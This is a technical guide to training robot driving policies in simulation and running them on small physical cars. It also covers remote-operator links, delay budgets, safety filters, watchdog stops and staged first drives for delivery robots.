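*System identification* means measuring a robot and correcting the simulator to match. The best argument for it is that some of the measurements are cheap. Han and colleagues first trained policies for a drifting car with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.8, but the policies did poorly on the real carpet. Many rounds of searching for better values in simulation didn't help reliably. They then dragged the car across the carpet with a spring scale that cost less than $5. The coefficient of friction is the pulling force divided by the car's weight, so for a 4 kg car, which weighs 39 N, a pulling force of 16 N gives a coefficient of about 0.4. They measured roughly this value and centred the training range on it.

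They also corrected the position of the simulated car's steering joints, which had made it turn in circles of a different size from the real car's. They added suspension, which the simulated car had lacked. The real car's suspension moves by 4 cm and shifts the weight between the wheels in a turn. Adding suspension also stopped the simulated car from jumping mid-drift, which had happened when its fast-spinning wheels sank into the simulated floor between time steps.

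For a camera-driven car, the simulated camera also needs to match the real one. Balaji and colleagues matched the cameras' height, angle, field of view and frame rate, and measured the speed and steering angle that each command produced. An engineer can also measure the actuation delay by filming the wheels alongside a light that flashes with each command, then counting the frames between the flash and the wheels' movement.

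Measurement is less useful for things that change, such as the battery, the weather and the floor. Muratore and colleagues point out that even a carefully measured simulator remains an approximation, and they report a consensus that more accuracy alone won't close the gap between simulation and reality. Some engineers avoid simulating the motors. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) describes work by Truong and colleagues in which the policy chose only the speeds, and the robot's own controller adjusted the motors to reach them. This suits a delivery robot whose policy already outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, though the controller's delays remain.

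### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation varies the simulation parameters that an engineer can't measure or keep constant. According to Muratore and colleagues, training programs most commonly draw new values once per episode. Redrawing physical dimensions at every step could have impossible results, such as wheels that grow and lift the car off the floor, but sensor noise and small pushes can change at every step.

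The sample ranges below are for a one-tenth-scale car. Some values come from Han and colleagues, Balaji and colleagues, and *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing* (Chu, Wei and colleagues, 2020). The rest are illustrative, and an engineer should replace them with measurements.

| Parameter | Range | New value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction between tyre and floor | 0.3 to 0.5 | Each episode | Midpoint from Han and colleagues, width illustrative |
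| Mass of the car | ±10% | Each episode | Illustrative |
| Speed for a given throttle command | 80% to 110% of nominal | Each episode | Illustrative |
| Steering offset | ±2° | Each episode | Illustrative |
| Delay from command to movement | 20 to 120 ms | Each episode | Illustrative |
| Camera tilt | ±2° | Each episode | Illustrative |
| Noise on steering and throttle | Up to 10% | Each step | Balaji and colleagues |
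| Error in estimated position | Standard deviation of 2 cm | Each step | Illustrative |
| Noise on each pixel | Standard deviation of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 | Each image | Chu and colleagues |
| Hue, saturation and brightness | Each multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 | Each image | Chu and colleagues |

Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with the few parameters that matter most and including one that is visible on screen, to check that the program applies the values. The noise should also be about as large as the real sensor's, because too little noise has no effect and too much prevents learning.

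The drawback of wide randomisation ranges is that the policy must drive in a way that works across all of them. Chu and colleagues found that randomising the camera images helped a simulated DeepRacer car finish more laps on an unfamiliar-looking track but made it drive more slowly. The lower speed is a disadvantage for a racing car, but a delivery company may prefer it.

A more serious weakness is that the standard method limits only the average cost over all versions of the simulator. Suppose the corridor robot trains on four equally likely floors and crashes in 2%, 3%, 5% and 30% of episodes. The average is 10%, so it meets a limit of 0.1 crashes per episode. But if the real corridor has the slipperiest of these floors, the robot crashes in 30% of episodes. As and colleagues saw this kind of failure when a policy trained with plain domain randomisation met its limit in simulation but exceeded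 it on a remote-controlled car.

SPiDR addresses this problem by adding a penalty to the safety cost wherever the randomised simulators' predictions differ. At each step, the program sends the same action to several simulators with different parameters, computes the variance of the states they predict, and multiplies it by a weight to get the penalty. Suppose that, after a sharp swerve, three simulators place the robot 2, 4 and 6 cm to the left. The variance is 0.0004 m², so with a weight of 200 the penalty is 0.08, even if the robot hits nothing. After a gentle turn, the simulators might predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 cm, and the penalty would be 0.0002. The policy therefore learns to prefer manoeuvres whose outcome doesn't depend much on the unknown parameters. The rest of the training stays the same, so the Lagrangian method still works.

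As and colleagues report that SPiDR met the safety limit on both of their physical robots without further training, and performed at least as well as plain domain randomisation. This is probably the most direct evidence that a policy can still meet a safety limit after moving from simulation to a small car. They also prove that the limit holds on the robot if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch between simulation and robot. That condition is hard to check without driving the robot. For example, if none of the simulators includes motor cogging, they all predict the same smooth start, so the penalty there is close to zero. The penalty can also keep a robot away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

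### Wheeled Lab

Wheeled Lab connects low-cost model cars, including the F1Tenth, to Isaac Lab, a simulator that can run more than a thousand copies of a car at once on one graphics card. Han and colleagues used it to train policies with PPO for three tasks and ran each policy on a physical car without further training. The two cars were a HOUND, which costs about $3,000, and a MuSHR, which costs about $930.

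The first task was to drift around an oval. The researchers wrapped the HOUND's tyres in tape to reduce their grip and converted the car to rear-wheel drive. They trained the policy in 1,024 parallel environments with randomised physics, sensor noise and random pushes. It completed full laps at an average of about 1.6 m/s and slid at angles of up to 58° without losing control. When the car did spin, the policy often kept it turning through a full circle and then rejoined the track. A comparison policy, trained in 64 environments without randomisation, noise or pushes, couldn't get through a turn on the real car without crashing or spinning. According to Han and colleagues, earlier drifting policies trained by reinforcement learning had needed further training on the real car.

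In the second task, a MuSHR had to reach a goal on the other side of an area with walls and ramps, using a height map of the 2.5 by 2.5 m area around it. The main policy, again trained in 1,024 environments, drove over the ramp and around the obstacles. The comparison policy, trained in 128 environments, mostly avoided anything with height, and when it did climb the ramp, it soon fell off the side.

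The third task was to follow a figure-of-eight path of white foam tiles surrounded by black ones, using a greyscale image of 40 by 60 pixels. During training, the researchers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the images and blurred them. A trial counted as a success if the robot finished a lap without stopping for more than five seconds. The policy succeeded in 3 of 5 trials with the image changes and 0 of 5 without them. A convolutional network, a type usually better suited to images, succeeded in 1 of 5 with the changes and 0 of 5 without. Han and colleagues suspect that it fitted the simulated images too closely.

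The visual test changed only the image treatment, so it isolates a cause, though from very few trials. The drift and elevation comparisons do not isolate a cause, because their comparison policies lacked randomisation, noise and pushes, and also trained in far fewer parallel environments. The drift comparison policy trained for the same number of rounds, so it had only a sixteenth of the experience. It never learned to drift even in simulation, so its failure on the car is weak evidence about transfer.

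The cars also had help that a delivery robot wouldn't have on a sidewalk. A motion capture system, which tracks a car with cameras around the room, supplied the visual policy's speed and turning rate. In the drift task, it occasionally corrected the car's own position estimate, at most once a second, although Han and colleagues also show successful runs without it. The elevation policy took its local map from a complete map of the area made beforehand. Wheeled Lab is good evidence that cheap cars can carry out difficult manoeuvres learned in simulation, but it didn't train its policies under a safety limit or test one.

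### Altering the training images

The image changes in the third task are a form of domain randomisation called *image augmentation*. They add little work and don't require a better simulator, and the early DeepRacer results also support using them. Balaji and colleagues tested each policy in 30 trials covering two speeds, sunlight, a track without barriers and a second track made of tape. A policy trained without augmentation succeeded in 13 trials, and one trained with random colour changes succeeded in 26. A policy trained with all of the image changes combined succeeded in only 18, so more variety isn't always better.

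The same tests show that a simulator score can be a poor predictor of driving on a real track. A policy trained at a top speed of 0.33 m/s completed the simulated track but succeeded in only 4 of the 30 real trials. One trained at 2.33 m/s averaged 58% of the way around the simulated track, yet succeeded in 24. Balaji and colleagues got better predictions from a harder simulated test, which added noise to the commands and used several starting points and both directions of travel. An engineer can use such a test to choose which version of a policy to put on the robot.

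Altering a training image must not change the correct steering command. Shifting the image sideways can change it, because the car then appears to be somewhere else on the track, so Chu and colleagues left out shifts and rotations. They trained a fast "teacher" policy on clean images, then trained a "student" to give the teacher's commands when it saw altered versions of the same images. On a track with different lighting and background, which was also simulated, the teacher finished 18.4% of its laps and the best student finished 52%, with laps 0.23 seconds faster on average. In the DeepRacer tests, however, sideways shifts raised the score from 13 to 22 out of 30, perhaps because a policy trained by reinforcement learning does not copy stored commands.

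### Simpler observations

Details that a policy never receives can't affect its output. The nine lidar distances in the racing comparison contain no colours or shadows, and the greyscale images in Wheeled Lab contain no hue. But leaving out details also removes useful information. A policy can't tell a person from a post using nine distances alone, and a narrow object may fall between two beams.

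*Transferable RL for Real-World Navigation Using Semantic Segmentation and Bird’s-Eye View Abstraction* (Schlereth-Groh, Yöndem and Tavakoli Kolagari) simplifies camera images in two stages. One network marks the drivable part of the image, and a geometric calculation turns the result into a black-and-white map seen from above. A second network steers by this map, so it can learn in a very simple racing game. For a new place, only the first network needs retraining, and 250 hand-marked images were enough for two simulators with clear lane markings. An engineer can also check the map to see whether a mistake came from the vision or the steering.

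Their policy completed the course in three simulators, faster than a human driver in one and slower in two. The third simulator supplied the drivable area, so this test reveals little about the vision network. The only attempt on a physical car failed because of communication problems with the motors, although the abstract mentions robust navigation in the real world. The approach is sensible, but this study provides no evidence that it transfers to a robot.

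### Translating images between domains

Image translation uses pictures from the robot's own camera to make real and simulated images more alike. The pictures don't need to be paired with simulated ones or labeled with correct commands. This method makes the most sense when the engineer can easily collect camera footage but can't describe how it differs from the simulator's images.

Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni (2022), in *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compared image translation with domain randomisation in Duckietown, the model town in which Duckiebots drive. Their policies learned to imitate a program that steered using the simulated robot's exact position. For translation, they trained a network on 1,024 simulated and 1,024 real images to convert both kinds into a shared code, which the policy used to steer. A policy trained with each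 method then drove two runs of up to 60 seconds on a real track.

| Method | Average time on the track | Average road tiles in the correct lane |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 60 s | 20 |
| Image translation | 60 s | 18.5 |
| Neither | 1 s | 4.5 |

Both methods kept the robot on the track for the full time, and two runs are too few to show which is better. The figures for the untreated policy look inconsistent, since 4.5 tiles in one second would be more than 13 times as fast as the randomised policy. The untreated policy clearly failed on the robot, however, and its simulation results had not predicted this. In simulation, it drove slightly farther than the randomised policy (5.67 tiles against 5.32) and also stayed on the road for the full test.

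With results this close, domain randomisation seems the better first choice because it needs no real images. Díez and Aznar warn that a translation network trained to produce realistic pictures may alter or remove an obstacle. Lőrincz and colleagues saw their network replace everything above the horizon with blue sky, which is harmless in Duckietown but could hide the upper half of a pedestrian on a sidewalk.

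Díez and Aznar's method works with compressed images instead of realistic ones. An *autoencoder* pairs an encoder network, which reduces an image to a short code, with a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from that code. They trained one on 45,225 simulated images of a corridor, using codes of 32 numbers. Then they kept the decoder fixed and retrained a copy of the encoder on 4,556 real images, so that real views would get codes similar to those of matching simulated views. A small network learned to use the codes to choose among forward, left, right and stop.

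On 186 real test images, the full method chose the correct command 90.9% of the time. Training on real images alone gave 67.2%, and training on simulated images alone gave less than 35%, where random guessing would give 25%. Image augmentation again made a large difference, and without it the method's accuracy was only 47.1%. However, the method coped poorly with changes in brightness, contrast and colour, which is a serious weakness for a robot that has to drive in changing light. Its accuracy fell to 66% and 59% on two sets of real images altered in these ways, while the network trained only on real images scored above 80% on both.

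Díez and Aznar also let a low-cost robot explore the corridor, with a laptop running the networks because the robot's own computer was too slow. It avoided walls, columns and a wastepaper bin, and it stopped when a person's hand or feet appeared in front of the camera. At one point it drove under a chair and paused there. They describe the route in detail but don't report a collision rate over repeated runs, so although the policy can drive the corridor, it's unclear how often it would hit something.

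## Building the remote steering link

An operator has to be ready to take over during a new policy's first drives. The remote link's delay plus the operator's reaction time determines which accidents the operator can prevent.

### The parts of the link

*Open Source Software for Teleoperated Driving* (Schimpe, Feiler and colleagues, 2021) describes software that is a good template for a small robot. Its developers ran it on an F1Tenth car and a full-size Audi. An encoder on the vehicle compresses the camera's pictures. Without compression, a colour stream of 640 by 480 pixels at 15 pictures a second would need about 110 megabits per second, more than many mobile connections can send. The software uses H.264, a common video format that compresses quickly, and can lower the resolution or the data rate when the network is poor.

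Steering commands travel over UDP, a protocol that sends each message once and doesn't wait for lost ones. Status messages use TCP, which resends lost messages and delivers everything in order. TCP is a bad choice for steering because when a command is lost, newer ones have to wait for it to be resent, and by the time it arrives, the robot has moved and the command is out of date.

The operator's screen shows the video, the speed, and an outline of the ground the vehicle will cover if the steering stays as it is. The operator steers with a wheel or joystick, and a program converts its position into a command. Plain buttons aren't enough, because robots with continuously varying commands need joysticks or pressure-sensitive triggers, according to *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), which describes remote-controlled trash barrels.

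On the robot, a program checks each incoming command. An on-board switch then receives the policy action and the human action and passes one to the low-level controller. The controller converts it into motor power and wheel angle, and corrects the result using measurements from the wheels. It can control speed poorly when the robot moves slowly. Schimpe and colleagues' F1Tenth car followed steering commands reliably, but its speed was erratic below 3 km/h (0.8 m/s), the range an operator would use to creep past an obstacle.

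Anything that has to work when the network fails must run on the robot. That includes the command checks, the switch, the low-level controller, the safe stop and any program that brakes for obstacles. The camera and encoder must also be on the robot. The policy can run elsewhere, as it did in the FlowPilot trials, but then a network failure cuts it off too. Route planning, the operator's display and long-term storage can all run on a remote computer. If people do all the driving, the robot needs very little computing power. The trash barrels used a Raspberry Pi 4 (a cheap single-board computer) and a separate motor controller.

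### Four forms of remote control

An operator doesn't have to steer continuously. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, sort the methods by how much of the driving the person takes over. Four of them suit small robots:

| Form | What the network must provide | What the operator must do | Training data it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
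| Direct steering | Short, steady delays in both directions | Watch and steer continuously | A human action for every observation |
| Shared control (software on the robot softens or corrects commands) | Almost the same as direct steering | Watch and steer continuously, and cope with a robot that doesn't always obey | A human action and a corrected command, which may differ |
| Setting waypoints (the robot plans a path through points the operator marks) | A clear picture; a delay of a second or more is acceptable if the robot is standing still | Understand the scene and mark a few points | A path for each scene, but no human steering |
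| Approving a proposed manoeuvre | A clear picture and one short reply | Judge whether a proposal is safe | A choice between proposals |

Direct steering leaves the most useful records for a policy that outputs speeds and steering. With waypoints, the robot's own planner does the steering, so a policy that copied those commands would be copying the planner rather than the human driver. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five delivery-robot policies on 40.71 hours of remote steering by drivers told to drive smoothly and not spill the food. In simulated tests, the best policy made 70% of its deliveries on time and intact. The other four, trained on the same recordings, made between 0% and 10%, so good recordings are not sufficient.

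There is little evidence on which form works best. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found only one study that compared direct steering with drawing a path for the vehicle to follow. In that study, which used a simulation, drawing a path worked better under delay and poor grip but took longer.

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through road works by choosing a proposed path, placing waypoints or drawing a path with the mouse. Choosing a path scored highest for usability (82 out of 100, against 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing) and caused the least workload. However, the simulation had no network delay or direct steering, and the cars handled speed and collision avoidance themselves. The study also relied on the car proposing a usable path, which a policy may be unable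 to do if it has misread the scene.

Direct steering seems the best choice for the first drives of a new policy because it works even when the robot's perception has failed, and it records what the person would have done at each step. Waypoints and approvals make more sense later, when a mostly reliable robot stops and signals for help.

### Software that corrects the operator

Shared control can go wrong if the software averages the policy's and the operator's commands. Suppose a box stands in the robot's way, the policy steers 20° left and the operator steers 20° right. Either command would miss the box, but the average would drive the robot straight into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on a robot arm by applying the safety check after blending the commands. A driving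 robot also needs to check the blended command.

A safety filter can also leave the operator's commands alone unless they are dangerous. The simplest version overrides the driver only when an accident is about to become unavoidable. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas describes a gentler filter from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute. Its Q-value, Q(s, a), scores safety instead of reward. It is the margin the car can still keep from a crash or the track edge if it takes action a in situation s and then drives as safely as possible. V(s) is the largest margin that any action offers in that situation. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the driver's that doesn't reduce the margin too quickly.

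Suppose the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step and V is 50 cm. The filter then accepts any action with a Q-value of at least 40 cm. If the operator's turn of 30° per second would leave 20 cm and a turn of 15° per second would leave 40 cm, the robot turns at 15° per second. The next step must leave at least 32 cm, and the one after that 26 cm. The robot can get very close to the wall, but the corrections start early and the margin never reaches zero if the Q-values are right. The Princeton filter learned its Q-values in a racing simulator, so on a physical robot the sim-to-real gap would affect the filter as well as the policy.

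In a simulator study with 83 participants, this filter kept failures close to zero and was at least as safe as the last-moment version. Drivers also felt more in control and drove more smoothly. Participants raced at the simulator itself, so the study provides little evidence about steering through a delayed link.

Results from other robots are less impressive. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control with a button that switched a simulated telepresence robot between manual and automatic driving, and found similar outcomes. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy* (2025) reported that shared control of a legged robot cut the time operators spent moving the joystick from 88% to 42% of each trial, without a statistically significant gain in safety. Shared control probably makes the operator's work easier, but a plain switch is simpler to build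 and gives each takeover a clear start and end. If a filter changes the operator's commands, the robot should store the original ones too.

### Measuring the delay

The camera-to-screen delay is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. An engineer can measure it by pointing the robot's camera at a running clock, placing the operator's screen beside the clock and filming both. The difference between the two displayed times is the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) used this method and notes that a single reading can be off by up to 17 ms when the equipment runs at 60 frames a second. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) instead used a flashing light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the screen. Most of its readings were between 150 and 160 ms, and a 5G network would add about 20 ms.

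The delay can be longer on small vehicles. Schimpe and colleagues measured 241 ms on the F1Tenth car and 104 ms on the Audi, which had a cable connection and a fast gaming monitor. The F1Tenth camera took 15 frames a second, so up to 67 ms could pass before it captured an event, compared with 25 ms at the Audi's 40 frames a second. Raising the frame rate is therefore an easy first improvement.

The engineer must also measure the time from a joystick movement to the wheels' response, because, as *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) points out, video measurements don't capture it. On the Audi, a steering command took about 100 ms to reach the car, turn the wheels and show up in the readings sent back. The network's round-trip time is easy to look up but is a poor substitute for either measurement. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint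 Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) reports round-trip times but cautions that they don't represent the visual delay its participants experienced.

Mobile network delays vary, particularly while the vehicle is moving, so a single measurement at a desk isn't enough. The engineer should log delays along the actual route and look at the slowest 1% as well as the average.

### How delay affects driving

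In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people drove a simulated mobile robot by joystick with command delays from 0 to 500 ms. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed farther from the path, with the first statistically significant change in both measures between 200 and 300 ms. Their brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests they were already working harder to compensate.

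The simulation delayed only the commands. On a physical robot, video delay adds to the command delay, so the F1Tenth car's 241 ms of video delay may already be enough to affect driving. Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 ms, partly because speed and brain activity changed little between 400 and 500 ms. That seems a weak basis for a safety limit, because performance was already well below normal when it levelled off.

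Ding and Eskandarian (2026), in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, tested a physical one-tenth-scale car over a 4G network. Commands took about 100 ms to reach the car and signals took about 300 ms to come back. The researchers then raised the command delay to as much as 500 ms. Drivers changed lanes, stopped, and had the distance between their wheels and the lane border measured, with three trials per condition. These are the results in the lab without steering assistance:

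| Command delay | Margin at 0.65 m/s | Margin at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 33 cm | 29 cm |
| 300 ms | 30 cm | 10 cm |
| 400 ms | 25 cm | 7 cm over the line |
| 500 ms | 25 cm | 15 cm over the line |

(The paper's text places the 15 cm crossing on a banked road outdoors, while its table places it in the lab.)

When the 300 ms return delay is included, the car travels about half a metre during the total delay both at 1.2 m/s with the shortest delay and at 0.65 m/s with the longest. The margins are also similar, at 29 and 25 cm. There were only three trials, but they suggest that the distance travelled during the delay matters more than the delay itself, and that driving slowly can make up for a poor network.

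Ding and Eskandarian's remedy is a program on the car that learns during the drive to compensate for slopes, wind and grip. It also encodes the signals so that delay doesn't make the control system unstable. With the program running, the margin was at least 20 cm in every condition. The largest speed error outdoors, at 2 m/s with a 500 ms delay, fell from 1.3 to 0.6 m/s. But the program doesn't shorten the delay, so it can't help an operator who sees an obstacle too late.

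### A delay budget at 1.5 m/s

Suppose a delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and something appears in its path. The video takes 150 ms to reach the operator, who needs 700 ms to notice the obstacle and react. The command takes 50 ms to reach the robot, and the brakes take another 50 ms to respond. The end-to-end delay is 950 ms, during which the robot travels 1.5 × 0.95 = 1.43 m.

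The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², braking adds 2.25/3 = 0.75 m, for a total of about 2.2 m.

The operator's reaction makes up almost three quarters of the delay, so a faster network helps only a little. Even if the video and the command arrived instantly, the robot would still need 1.9 m to stop. Streeter (2026) writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that people typically respond to a signal in less than a second when focused and in up to two seconds when distracted. He also puts the deceleration of Serve's delivery robots under braking at roughly 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s². The table applies these figures to the example and adds an on-board program assumed to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes within 100 ms.

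| Who brakes | Delay | Stopping distance at 1.5 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4.9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | 0.95 s | 2.2 m | 1.7 m |
| Distracted operator (2 s reaction) | 2.25 s | 4.1 m | 3.6 m |
| On-board program | 0.10 s | 0.9 m | 0.4 m |

At 8 km/h, the sidewalk speed of the Avride and Coco robots, the attentive operator would need almost 3.8 m to stop at the gentler braking rate. At 0.75 m/s, 0.9 m would be enough. Slowing the robot is therefore the simplest way to make a remote operator more useful, and it makes sense near doorways and blind corners.

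If a person steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead, the robot reaches them after 0.67 seconds, before the operator has reacted. A pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers about 2.7 m while the operator reacts and the robot brakes, so the operator has to recognise the danger while the robot and pedestrian are still about 5 m apart. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) found that roughly knee-high delivery robots in a busy part of Seoul frequently had near-collisions with hurried pedestrians, who seldom looked down.

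A remote person can avert hazards that develop over several seconds or are visible from several metres away, such as a slow drift towards a wall, a closed sidewalk, a flight of steps, or a route into a crowd. The robot itself must handle people who step out or change direction, dogs, opening doors, and sudden steering errors beside a kerb. *A novel platform for internet-based mobile robot systems* (2016) describes an early internet-controlled robot that drove at up to 1.5 m/s with a video delay of about two seconds. The robot could be up to 3 m past the position shown in the operator's video, so it had to avoid obstacles by itself.

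### Switching between the policy and the operator

The operator has priority over the policy. When the operator presses a button or moves the joystick beyond a small dead zone, the switch passes on the human action. The dead zone keeps a worn joystick from triggering takeovers by itself. Letting go of the joystick should stop the robot, and returning control to the policy should require a separate button. Otherwise the robot can't tell whether the operator wants to wait or has finished steering.

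The operator can have priority over the policy without having priority over the on-board obstacle brake, because the operator's picture is older than the robot's own measurements. But the brake sometimes reacts to harmless objects, such as a plastic bag in the way, so the operator needs a way to override it at very low speed.

The second rule is that steering must not jump at handover. If the policy is steering 15° left and the operator's joystick is centred, an immediate switch would straighten the wheels abruptly. The robot can instead ramp from the old angle to the new one by at most, say, 3° every 50 ms, which would spread this 15° change over a quarter of a second. Braking commands should skip the ramp. A ramp from left to right briefly points the wheels straight ahead, which carries the same danger as averaging two commands, so the robot should slow down during the change.

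Handing over control while the robot is stopped avoids most of these problems. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts describe a sequence in which the vehicle detects a problem, notifies the operator and brings itself to a safe state, usually a stop. The operator connects and assesses the scene before taking over, and keeps watching for a while after handing control back. This sequence depends on the robot detecting its own problem, so an operator who spots an error the robot has missed must still be able to take over while it moves.

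### Stale commands and the safe stop

Each command should carry a sequence number and the time the operator's computer sent it. The robot ignores any command with a lower number than the last one it accepted, and any command older than a set limit, such as 200 ms. Without these checks, a network that freezes for a second and then delivers everything at once could make the robot carry out a second's worth of old steering.

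The age check works only if the robot's and operator's clocks agree. If the operator's clock is 150 ms ahead, a command that is 300 ms old appears to be 150 ms old, and the robot accepts it. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) synchronised its computers' clocks with Chrony before measuring delays. The robot can also stamp each picture with its own clock, and the operator's computer can return the stamp of the latest displayed picture with every command. The robot can then calculate that picture's age using only its own clock. This also reveals a frozen video feed, which command timestamps alone would miss. Engineers can later use the same stamps to match each human action to the right observation.

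A *watchdog timer* starts the robot's safe stop if no valid command arrives before it runs out. Every accepted command resets the timer. With a timeout of 200 ms, a robot at 1.5 m/s rolls 0.3 m before braking begins and another 0.75 m while braking, just over a metre in all. While the policy is driving, the operator's computer should send regular "still connected" messages so the robot also stops if it loses contact with the operator.

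A shorter timeout reduces how far the robot rolls after losing the connection but causes more unnecessary stops. With a 200 ms timeout, if the link carries 20 commands a second and one gap in 10,000 is longer than the timeout, the robot stops about once every eight minutes. The timeout should be based on delays measured along the route. The timer should run in the motor controller if possible, so that it still works when the main computer crashes. Once the connection returns, the robot should stay still until the operator deliberately restarts it.

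Some systems build a stop into each command. Majstorović and colleagues describe a method by Hoffmann and colleagues that converts every movement of the wheel and pedals into a short planned path ending in a standstill. Each new command replaces the old path, and if none arrives, the vehicle completes the last path and stops. *FoReCo* (2022) instead forecasts the missing commands so that a remotely controlled robot arm can keep moving. That is riskier on a sidewalk, since a forecast based on past joystick movements can't account for a person who has just stepped in front of the robot.

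Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that loses its connection halfway across a street is probably safer finishing the crossing, if its own sensors show the way is clear. Before the first drive, engineers should decide for each part of the route whether the robot should stop or keep going if it loses its connection.

### Authenticating commands

Anyone who can send messages to the robot's network address could try to steer it, so the robot should accept only commands with a valid *message authentication code*, a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The robot computes the code again with its own copy of the key and discards the command if the two codes differ. An attacker without the key can't get the robot to accept a forged or altered command.

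The code must cover the robot's identity, the session, the command number and the time, as well as the speed and steering. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "full speed ahead" command and send it again later, or send it to another robot. Each robot should have its own key, so that one stolen robot doesn't expose the others, and should accept only one operator at a time. Established tools such as an encrypted virtual private network provide much of this and also keep strangers from watching the video.

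Authentication doesn't help if an attacker takes over the operator's computer, because the forged commands then carry valid codes. The on-board speed limit and obstacle brake reduce the danger in that case. Authentication also doesn't prevent radio jamming, but the watchdog stops the robot if that happens.

### What a remote operator misses

A remote driver sees less than someone on the spot. In *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, drivers of a full-size vehicle found their view slightly limited even with three screens covering about 180°. They also missed the feel of the controls and the vehicle's movement. Many small robots have only a single forward camera, which shows far less and would miss a child beside a rear wheel. Side and rear cameras help, but they have to share its network capacity, so it is often better to show nearby obstacles as simple marks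 from a distance sensor.

Speed is hard to judge on a screen. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten people described driving videos, and some misjudged the vehicle's speed. Missing sound may contribute. *A perspective review on the role of engine sound in speed perception* describes an experiment in which people judged filmed driving to be slower when the car noise was 5 decibels quieter. A small electric robot makes little noise, and many links carry no sound. A speed display and a speed cap on the robot are simple precautions.

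Attention is a harder problem because it fades when little happens. According to *Underload on the Road*, performance in monitoring tasks drops mainly within the first 15 minutes and then levels off. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* notes that people detect fewer events and react more slowly as time passes. Yet Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) observe in *Attune* that robot operators often watch camera feeds for long periods.

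A better policy can make this worse. If a robot drives at 1.5 m/s and needs one takeover per kilometre, its operator has to act about every 11 minutes. At one takeover per five kilometres, the wait is almost an hour. The 700 ms reaction time in the delay budget is then optimistic, especially if one person watches several robots. Short shifts should help, but they can't remove the problem because most of the decline comes early.

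Warnings through a sense other than sight are promising. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a vest that vibrated on the side from which a simulated vehicle was approaching. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with video alone, and their workload was no higher. But the trials were short, awareness was self-rated, and the task was to report hazards, not to steer. On a real link, a vest can also signal only the hazards that the robot's sensors have detected.

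An operator who hasn't been watching needs still longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies of drivers inside automated cars, gives a mean of 2.72 seconds between an alert and the driver's response, with averages in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. If the operator takes 2.72 seconds to react, the robot in the delay budget needs 5.2 m to stop. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that drivers who react fast sometimes brake abruptly or swerve. People who passively supervise reliable machines may also have trouble working out what has gone wrong and what to do about it, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*.

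A robot that calls for help should stop first, then show the operator the last few seconds of video and the reason for the call. During a new policy's first drives, when the robot often won't detect its own mistakes, the operator should watch one robot continuously with a hand on the joystick.

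## First drives and learning on the physical robot

Once the remote link works, the policy can drive the robot for the first time. Even a good policy fails at once if the steering motor is wired backwards, so it makes sense to start where mistakes do little damage and add risk gradually.

### Four stages of first drives

The stages below are a reasonable default for the corridor robot. The numbers are illustrative.

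| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels off the ground | The robot stands on a block while the policy runs on live sensor data | The wheels turn as commanded, and the joystick, the stop button and a cut network connection each work 20 times out of 20 |
| Person drives, policy runs unused | The computer records the policy action and the human action at every step | Every policy action is ready in time, large disagreements occur in under 1% of steps, and an engineer has reviewed each one |
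| Low speed in an enclosed area | The policy drives at 0.3 m/s between soft barriers, with nobody inside | 29 runs in a row without a contact or a takeover, repeated at each higher speed |
| Wider use | The policy drives part of its real route while an operator watches this robot only | A set distance, such as 10 km, without a takeover to prevent a collision, before adding a busier street or a higher speed |

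Lifting the wheels tests the wiring and the stops, but it says nothing about grip or braking distance because the wheels carry no load.

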